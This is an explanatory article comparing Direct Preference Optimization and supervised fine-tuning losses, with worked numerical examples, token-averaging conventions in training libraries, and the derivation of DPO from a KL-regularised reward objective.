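# Direct Preference Optimization and supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy: how the two objectives differ

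## What does each loss compute for one training example?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both change the behavior of a language model that has already been trained on a large body of text. SFT trains the model on prompts paired with answers the developers want it to give, making those answers more probable. DPO uses prompts with two answers each, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures these changes against a second, frozen model, usually a copy of the first made before DPO training.

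Both methods train a model by gradient descent on a loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at the task the loss encodes. Sebastian Raschka, in a short comparison of the two, writes that DPO commonly follows pretraining and SFT, but that the DPO loss does not require this order. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the newer method, as a substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model on human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO keeps the comparisons and drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Developers adopted it quickly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among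 the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

The DPO and supervised fine-tuning losses are both cross-entropies, and minimizing either one is maximum likelihood estimation. The common descriptions of the choice as "DPO versus cross-entropy" or as preference learning versus maximum likelihood are therefore misleading. Computing each loss by hand on a single example helps show how they differ.

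### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy. The policy here is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The subscript in $\pi_\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters.

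The answer "blue." to the prompt "The sky is" might split into two tokens, "blue" and the full stop. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and the full stop after it a probability of 0.2, the answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Products like this shrink fast, so programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is −0.693 plus −1.609, or −2.303, which is the natural logarithm of 0.1. This sum is the answer's log-probability. It is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer. A long answer can have a tiny probability even if none of its tokens is very unlikely. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.135 each give a log-probability of about −40, which is a probability of about 4 in a billion billion.

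Cross-entropy measures how badly a predicted distribution $q$ fits a target distribution $p$:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_v p(v) \log q(v)$$

If the target puts all its probability on one outcome, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that $q$ gave to that outcome, because every other term is zero. Both SFT and DPO use targets of this kind.

Cross-entropy is closely related to the KL divergence, the sum of $p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ over all outcomes, which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of $p$. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the order matters. The divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.37. The DPO loss as programmers write it contains no KL divergence, but the formula comes from an objective that rewards good answers and penalizes the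 policy's KL divergence from the frozen baseline.

The DPO loss also uses the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at 0, about 0.731 at 1 and about 0.269 at −1.

### The SFT loss

A training example for SFT is a prompt $x$ and one target answer $y$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

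At each position, the target distribution assigns probability 1 to the next token in the demonstration and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary, so the cross-entropy is minus the model's log-probability of that next token. SFT is in effect a series of classification problems, one per token, where each vocabulary entry is a class. The earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ always come from the demonstration, even if the model would have written different ones.

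*SFT Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, gives the same sum and calls it the "token-level cross-entropy loss". It also describes the aim as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the target sequence given the input. These are the same quantity because, as the second equality in the formula shows, the token cross-entropies add up to minus the log-probability of the whole answer.

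That equality depends on leaving the prompt out of the sum. TRL does this by default when the data come as separate prompts and completions. If the user turns that default off or supplies plain text, the loss also covers the prompt's tokens, and training raises the likelihood of the prompt and the answer together. For conversational data, a separate option restricts the loss to the assistant's messages.

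### The DPO loss

DPO takes a prompt and a preference pair, meaning two answers to that prompt, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for the winner) and the other rejected ($y_l$). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the matching TRL page, illustrates the format with "The sky is", followed by "blue." as the chosen answer and "green." as the rejected one. The frozen baseline is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Unless the user supplies another, TRL takes the policy as it stood before DPO training began. For one pair the loss is

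$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ of an answer is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability. A log-ratio of 2 means that the answer is about 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and −2 means that it is about 7.4 times less probable.

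DPO scores an answer by multiplying its log-ratio by a coefficient, $\beta$ (beta), and this score is called the implicit reward. In RLHF, a separate network produces the score. Beta is also the coefficient on the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived. Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. TRL's default is also 0.1.

The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. Under the assumption that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference in their rewards. The sigmoid of the margin is therefore the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

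The DPO loss is also a cross-entropy, but over two outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and let $z$ be 1 if the labeller preferred $y_w$ and 0 if the labeller preferred $y_l$. The binary cross-entropy is $-[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)]$. The data format always puts the preferred answer in the chosen slot, so $z$ is always 1 and the loss reduces to $-\log p$.

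Rafailov and colleagues call the DPO loss both a "maximum likelihood objective" and a "binary cross entropy objective", and both names are accurate. SFT maximises the likelihood of an answer given a prompt, while DPO maximises the likelihood of a preference label given a prompt and two answers. The two answers are part of the input, like the photograph given to an image classifier, and the objective does not require either answer to be probable in itself. Lambert likewise derives the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the preference data under the Bradley-Terry model. RLHF developers fit an ordinary reward model with the same loss, and DPO changes only where the reward comes from.

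A preference label gives less information about quality than a demonstration is supposed to. As Sebastian Raschka points out, the chosen answer need not be the only valid one, and it may just have been the better of two weak candidates. SFT on that same answer would train the model to imitate it.

The original DPO code, which Rafailov and colleagues print in an appendix, groups the terms differently from the formula. It takes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers from both the policy and the reference model, four numbers in all. For each model, it subtracts the rejected answer's log-probability from the chosen answer's. It then subtracts the reference model's difference from the policy's and multiplies the result by beta. This gives the same margin as the formula, but makes it easier to see that the loss depends on the policy only through the difference between its two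 log-probabilities. Adding 5 to both, or subtracting 5 from both, doesn't change the loss.

### One pair worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, and beta is 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model.

If the policy starts as the reference model, both log-ratios are initially zero for every pair in any dataset. The margin is then zero, the sigmoid returns 0.5, and the DPO loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. In this example, the SFT loss on the chosen answer is 40.

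After some training, the policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −50. The log-ratios are now −2 and −12, so the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.2, and the margin is 1.0. The sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.731, and its negative logarithm, the DPO loss, is 0.313, a fall of more than half. Meanwhile, the SFT loss has risen from 40 to 42 because the chosen answer is now about 7.4 times less probable than before.

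The table below sets these two states beside two others that the policy might have reached instead.

| State of the policy | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss | SFT loss on the chosen answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start, equal to the reference | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | 40 |
| Both answers fall, the rejected one further | −42 | −50 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 42 |
| Only the chosen answer rises | −30 | −38 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 30 |
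| Both answers rise equally | −36 | −34 | 0 | 0.693 | 36 |

Either loss can improve while the other stays the same or gets worse. The second and third rows have the same DPO loss, although the chosen answer is about 160,000 times more probable in the third row. In the fourth row, the SFT loss has improved by 4 and the DPO loss is unchanged.

The case in the second row occurs in practice. Lambert describes DPO as lowering the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement. The DPO loss alone does not reveal this fall, so TRL also logs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers as separate metrics.

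In the first row, the reference model finds the rejected answer about 7.4 times more probable than the chosen one, but the DPO loss still starts at 0.693 because it counts only changes from the reference model. If training lowers the rejected answer's log-probability from −38 to −39 and leaves the chosen answer's at −40, the margin becomes 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.644. TRL's accuracy metric, which counts the pairs where the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, marks this pair as correct, even though the policy would still produce the rejected answer nearly three times as often as the chosen one.

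The sizes of the two losses, 40 for cross-entropy and 0.693 for DPO, cannot be usefully compared. The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-probability of a whole answer, summed over its tokens, so it grows with the answer's length, while the DPO loss is the negative log-probability of a single yes-or-no label.

### Summing and averaging over tokens

So far, both losses have used an answer's full log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Training code uses this sum for DPO, but for SFT it usually divides the sum by a token count.

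NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025), a file from its NeMo RL training library, implements both losses. NVIDIA labels the SFT loss "token-level" and the DPO loss "sequence-level". For SFT, the code adds up the token losses of a whole batch and divides by the number of valid tokens in that batch. For DPO, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's at each token, sums the differences over each answer, and takes the sigmoid of beta times the difference between the two sums. It averages over pairs only after these steps.

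Other libraries also average the loss. Hugging Face writes the SFT loss as a sum but defines the value that TRL logs as an average over non-masked tokens. If the chosen answer in the worked example is 20 tokens long, such a log would show its SFT loss rising from 2.0 to 2.1 rather than from 40 to 42. The cross-entropy function in PyTorch, the library on which most of this code is built, averages over the targets by default.

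The loss for a batch depends on how the program averages it. Suppose a batch contains the 20-token demonstration, with its loss of 40, and a 180-token demonstration with a loss of 270. Averaging over all 200 tokens gives 1.55, while averaging within each answer and then over the two answers gives 1.75. The long demonstration has 90% of the weight in the first average and half in the second. Developers have changed the weighting by accident when processing a batch in pieces to save memory. If a program averages the loss within each piece and accumulates the gradients, tokens in short pieces count for more than tokens in long ones. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* fixes this by summing the cross-entropy first and then dividing by an explicit count of items. The company's current documentation for custom losses still gives this method, counting all prediction targets in the batch.

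Dividing the SFT loss by the token count stops long demonstrations from dominating only if each answer has its own divisor. Cerebras' *Training with number of tokens loss scaling* gives roughly this reason for the division, saying that longer sequences would otherwise weigh too heavily in the loss. But a single divisor for the whole batch scales every answer alike, so the 180-token demonstration still has nine times as many terms as the 20-token one. The common divisor does keep the loss, and with it the size of a training step, comparable between batches with different numbers of tokens.

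In DPO the sum sits inside the sigmoid, and there its length has consequences that no rescaling of the loss can undo. Write $n_w$ and $n_l$ for the numbers of tokens in the two answers, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ for their average log-ratios per token. The margin is then

$$\beta \,(n_w d_w - n_l d_l)$$

If the log-probability of each token in a 20-token chosen answer rises by 0.05 relative to the reference model, the answer's log-ratio is 1 and, with beta at 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.1. The same shift per token in a 400-token answer gives an implicit reward of 2.0. If the rejected answer's log-probability has not changed, the predicted probability of preferring the chosen answer is about 0.52 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. In long answers, small changes per token can thus produce a large margin, and when the two answers in a pair differ in length, the same change per token affects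 the margin more in the longer one.

Averaging over tokens would remove this leverage, and it can change the sign of a pair's margin. In the worked example, the log-ratios are −2 for the chosen answer and −12 for the rejected one. If the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected answer has 150, the per-token log-ratios are −0.10 and −0.08. The summed margin is 1.0, which clearly favors the chosen answer, but the averaged margin is −0.002, which slightly favors the rejected one. The averaged loss would be 0.694, slightly higher than at the start of training.

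Current libraries offer averaging over tokens as an option for DPO. Hugging Face's TRL uses the summed sigmoid loss by default, but a separate loss type, `sigmoid_norm`, divides by the number of tokens. TRL's documentation credits the idea to SimPO, a later preference method, and describes it as a remedy for length bias in the original loss. Another TRL setting reduces the weight of the longer answer's tokens beyond the length of the shorter one; at its extreme, the setting ignores them. NVIDIA's NeMo RL has a flag for averaging the rewards over tokens, and its user guide, *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, shows how to turn it on when launching a run. AReaL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* also lists the original sigmoid loss as the default, and describes a variant called IPO that replaces the sigmoid with a squared error and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length.

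The default is to sum the token log probabilities because the DPO formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum. Dividing by length makes the loss compare average token log probabilities instead, and the loss no longer follows from the objective used to derive DPO. It also changes the scale of beta. For answers of about 100 tokens, averaging shrinks the margin roughly a hundredfold, so a beta of 0.1 that suits the summed loss would leave the averaged loss close to 0.693 for almost any policy near the reference model. A developer who switches conventions therefore has to choose beta again.

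## How is the DPO loss derived from a KL-regularised objective?

Before DPO, RLHF developers were already using reinforcement learning to look for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model. The log-ratios, the coefficient beta and the sum over tokens in the DPO loss all come from this optimisation problem. It has an exact solution that nobody can compute directly, but Rafailov and colleagues found a way to fit it to preference pairs.

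### The objective

Suppose that a function $r(x,y)$ assigns a number, the reward, to every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$. RLHF developers look for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers from the policy. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second term subtracts beta times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, so each unit of divergence offsets beta units of reward.

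Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Rafailov and colleagues want to avoid this because a learned reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it saw in training, and because a policy that always gives the same answer lacks diversity. They add that RLHF developers use reinforcement learning because an answer is a sequence of discrete samples, which makes the objective non-differentiable. The usual algorithm, PPO, repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy.

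### The closed-form optimum

If the policy can set its distribution for each prompt independently, it's enough to solve the problem for one prompt. With the prompt fixed, $r(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ can stand for $r(x,y)$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit under one average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

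Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, subtracting it is the same as putting $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the denominator:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

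This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all answers generally don't add up to one. With the prompt written out again, their sum is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

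The old denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer, its logarithm comes out of the average:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so only the KL term is left to minimise. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Multiplying by $-\beta$ to recover the original objective shows that its highest value for the prompt is $\beta \log Z(x)$, and that any other policy falls short by $\beta$ times its KL divergence to $\pi^*$.

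To see the formula at work, suppose that "The sky is" has only three possible answers and that beta is 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product with reference | Optimal probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "blue." | 0.2 | 1 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| "grey." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| "green." | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.179 |

The products add up to $Z(x) = 2.793$. The reference model has an average reward of 0.35 and no penalty. A policy that always answers "blue." gets a reward of 1, but subtracting its divergence penalty of 0.80 leaves only 0.20. The optimal policy scores 0.51 after its penalty. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy would answer "blue." 99% of the time, and with beta at 5, only 23% of the time, close to the reference model's 20%.

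Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same optimum by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The proof also makes explicit that an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward, because the optimum multiplies reference probabilities. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but Zhao notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

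The derivation so far assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as optimising over a "general non-parametric policy class". Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a class tabular, meaning that each combination of prompt and answer has its own freely adjustable probability. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are such combinations, so changing one answer's probability usually changes others too. The derivation can also hold under a weaker assumption. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only realisability, meaning that the optimal policy is one of the distributions the model can express.

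Kallus also considers a more general family of divergences, each built from a convex function $f$. The reward then equals $\beta f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For KL, $f(u) = u\log u$ and $f'(u) = \log u + 1$, so the log-ratio in DPO comes from the KL penalty. A different divergence from this family would give a different function of the same ratio.

### Why the partition function is out of reach

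Computing $\pi^*$ from the formula and training the policy to match it is impractical because the formula requires $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of exactly 20 tokens, and each one needs a reference probability and a reward.

$Z(x)$ is also the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers from the reference model, but estimating it by sampling is impractical because the exponential makes the estimate very noisy. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a reasonable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples if the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1. Most of the average comes from answers whose rewards are around ten standard deviations above the mean, which a realistic sample will never contain.

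The difficulty of computing $Z$ depends on the reward, though. Matrenok and colleagues replace each answer's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If the original rewards are continuous, these quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and $Z$ is exactly $\beta(\exp(1/\beta) - 1)$ for every prompt, or about 2,200 at a beta of 0.1. They can then train on single scored answers instead of pairs. However, their method needs a reward function to score the answers, which a dataset of preference labels doesn't include.

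### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues instead run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the closed-form solution and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\rho^*(y)$ is the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, $\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The second term is unknown, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt. In the example, the second term is 0.514 and the first term for "blue." is 0.486, which add up to the reward of 1.

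The equation adds no new assumptions and holds for any reward function, as long as beta is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. It doesn't yet help with training, because the developer knows only which of two answers a labeller preferred, not the reward or the optimal policy.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects preference labels to rewards. If two answers to one prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

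$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives the sigmoid form. In the example, "blue." has a reward 1 higher than "green.", so a labeller prefers it 73% of the time.

One way to derive the Bradley-Terry model is to assume that the labeller sees a noisy version of each answer's reward and picks the answer that looks better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that this gives the model if the difference between the two noisy scores follows a logistic distribution centred on the true reward gap, with a scale of one. The logistic distribution resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails.

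The assumed scale of the labellers' noise is fairly harmless. If the noise were twice as wide, DPO with beta at 0.1 would fit the optimum that the original objective has with beta at 0.2. The shape of the curve is a stronger assumption. Normally distributed noise would give a probit curve instead, and Kallus develops methods that fit the policy without assuming a particular curve.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four other assumptions, about the preferences themselves: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and labels are independent across pairs. Together these are quite strict. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each reward gap is about 1, and under the model they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that human preferences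 can violate this, for instance by running in cycles.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) argues in its abstract that DPO skips the reward-modelling stage but still depends heavily on the assumption that rewards for single answers can stand in for preferences between pairs. RLHF with a separate reward model usually makes the same assumption, so DPO is neither better nor worse in this respect.

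### How the partition function cancels

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression for the reward into it gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho^*(y_w) + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\rho^*(y_l) - \beta \log Z(x)\big)$$

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it disappears:

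$$\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho^*(y_w) - \beta\,\rho^*(y_l)\big)$$

In the example, beta times the log-ratio is 0.486 for "blue." and −0.514 for "green.". These values differ by 1, as the original rewards do, although neither value equals the reward of its answer.

The partition function $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share the same prompt. If a labeller compared answers to two different prompts, the two partition functions would generally differ and would not cancel. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z(x)$ also cancels for full rankings of more than two answers to one prompt under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings.

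### From preference probabilities to the loss

The last formula gives the probability of a preference label in terms of the optimal policy, which is still unknown. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and choose the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the likelihood of the dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over pairs gives

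$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss from the previous section, where $\rho$ is the log-ratio of the trainable policy to the reference policy. The KL penalty now appears only through $\beta$ and the reference probabilities in $\rho$.

A policy that minimises the loss is guaranteed to be the optimal policy $\pi^*$ only under a further assumption. With unlimited labels, the loss reaches its minimum when the predicted preference probabilities match the true ones for every pair in the data. This fixes the differences between the log-ratios of answers that labellers compared, but does not determine the log-ratio of an answer that appears in no pair.

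Suppose the only answers compared in the dataset for "The sky is" are "blue." and "green." The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.529 and 0.179. A policy that gives them one tenth of those probabilities, 0.053 and 0.018, has the same DPO loss but gives "grey." a probability of 0.93. If the data also compared "grey." with either of the others, all three log-ratios would be fixed relative to one another. Since the probabilities must sum to one, this would determine each probability.

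The pairs therefore have to cover the relevant answers. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study the case in which the reference model generated the pairs. Their global coverage condition requires that, for every policy and every answer, the policy's probability divided by the reference model's stays below some constant. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that offline methods such as DPO converge to the optimal policy. For RLHF with fresh samples from the policy, they show that it is enough for the bound to hold for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

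Global coverage is a demanding condition for a language model. If "every policy" includes one that always gives the same 20-token answer, the constant must be at least the inverse of that answer's reference probability. There are $10^{94}$ such answers, so some have a reference probability of $10^{-94}$ or less. The condition may then hold formally, but with a constant so large that the guarantee has little practical value.

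Kallus requires the pairs in the data to cover the pairs the reference model would produce, which looks like a milder condition. It holds automatically when both answers in each pair are independent samples from the reference model. It complements the condition from Song and colleagues, which requires the reference model to cover the policies that training might produce. Kallus's guarantee also assumes that every answer the reference model can give has a probability above some fixed floor, which brings back the same difficulty with long answers.

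In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model generates both answers and people label them. But the researchers expect developers to reuse public preference datasets, whose answers may come from a model that isn't publicly available. In that case, they first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference model, to bring it closer to the data. They did this in their dialogue experiment, so the SFT loss helped create the reference model used in the DPO loss.

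*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* credits DPO with avoiding a second approximation in RLHF, that a reward model trained on collected answers remains accurate on the answers the policy later samples. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy still assigns probabilities to answers missing from the data, so limited coverage causes much of the same problem in another form.

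### The implicit reward and what it can represent

The quantity inside the sigmoid is a difference between two implicit rewards,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\rho(y)$$

The implicit reward is the formula for the reward without $\beta \log Z(x)$. At the optimum in the example, the implicit rewards are 0.486, −0.014 and −0.514, each 0.514 lower than the original rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues prove two lemmas and a theorem to show that DPO loses no relevant information by dropping that term.

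Two reward functions are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to "The sky is" gives an equivalent reward function. A reward function and all its equivalents form a class.

By the first lemma, equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probabilities. No amount of preference data can therefore distinguish between equivalent reward functions, whether a developer trains a separate reward model or uses DPO.

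The second lemma is that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies $\exp(r/\beta)$ for every answer by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. It also multiplies $Z(x)$ by this factor, so the optimal probabilities stay the same. The shift that preference data leave undetermined therefore does not affect the optimal policy.

By Theorem 1, every class contains a reward function of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. To prove this, Rafailov and colleagues subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the formula for the reward it equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the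 reference model. In a further proposition, they show that each class has only one member of this form. If there were two, their policies' probabilities would differ by a common factor for each prompt, and since both sets of probabilities add up to one, that factor must be 1.

So writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences that some Bradley-Terry reward could produce. It picks the member of each class for which the partition function equals 1:

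$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1$$

A language model satisfies this constraint automatically, because it normalises its probabilities over the vocabulary at each token, which makes the probabilities of complete answers sum to one. The sum $Z(x)$, which is intractable for a separate reward model, therefore equals one when the reward is defined through a policy.

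The title of the DPO paper claims that a language model is "secretly a reward model". This is true in a precise sense: at every point in training, the policy is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective for its own implicit reward. At the start, that reward is zero for every answer and the optimum is the reference model. Training then changes the reward to fit the labels, without a separate search for the corresponding optimal policy.

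In Theorem 1, "some policy" can be any distribution, including those that no actual network can produce. Gopalan and colleagues describe the implicit rewards available to a real model as a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions. They prove that, with labels from a Bradley-Terry model, minimising the expected DPO loss picks the point on this surface whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by a KL divergence weighted by how often the data compare each pair. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. They consider it more typical for the true reward to lie off the surface, in which case the two methods can find different policies.

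The implicit reward also has no common zero across prompts. An implicit reward of 2 for an answer about cooking and 1 for an answer about tax law doesn't mean that the cooking answer is better. The implicit reward omits $\beta \log Z(x)$, which can differ between the two prompts, and the preference data don't compare answers to different prompts.

### The derivation of the SFT loss

Deriving the SFT loss takes one step. If the demonstrations are independent, their likelihood is the product of their probabilities under the policy, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of their SFT losses.

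The cross-entropy loss used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) involves no reward, Bradley-Terry model or reference model. SFT usually starts from a pretrained model, but that model's probabilities don't appear in the loss. Two SFT runs on the same data therefore minimise the same function of the policy's probabilities even if they start from different models, whereas changing the reference model in DPO generally changes the function being minimised.

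The DPO loss takes more steps to derive than the SFT loss because the training data are different. SFT trains on answers, and a language model already assigns a probability to every answer, so maximum likelihood applies directly. DPO trains on preference labels, each of which is a judgement about two answers, and a language model's output doesn't include a probability for such a judgement. Rafailov and colleagues therefore need the Bradley-Terry model to get from labels to rewards, and the KL-regularised objective to get from rewards to a policy.

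SFT assumes that the demonstrations are worth imitating, although this assumption does not appear in its derivation. Preference labels require a weaker assumption about the data, and Rafailov and colleagues note that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

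## What distribution over answers does each loss aim at?

With unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution over answers, training would end at the policy with the lowest average loss, which is the loss's target. SFT's target is the distribution of the training answers. DPO's target is the reference model's distribution, reweighted by exp(reward/beta).

For a single prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the demonstration is answer $y$. The average SFT loss is

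$$-\sum_y p(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when the policy equals $p$. SFT therefore trains the model to give each answer as often as it appears in the data, whether the answer is good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to know about the misconception, but they don't want the model to assert it half of the time.

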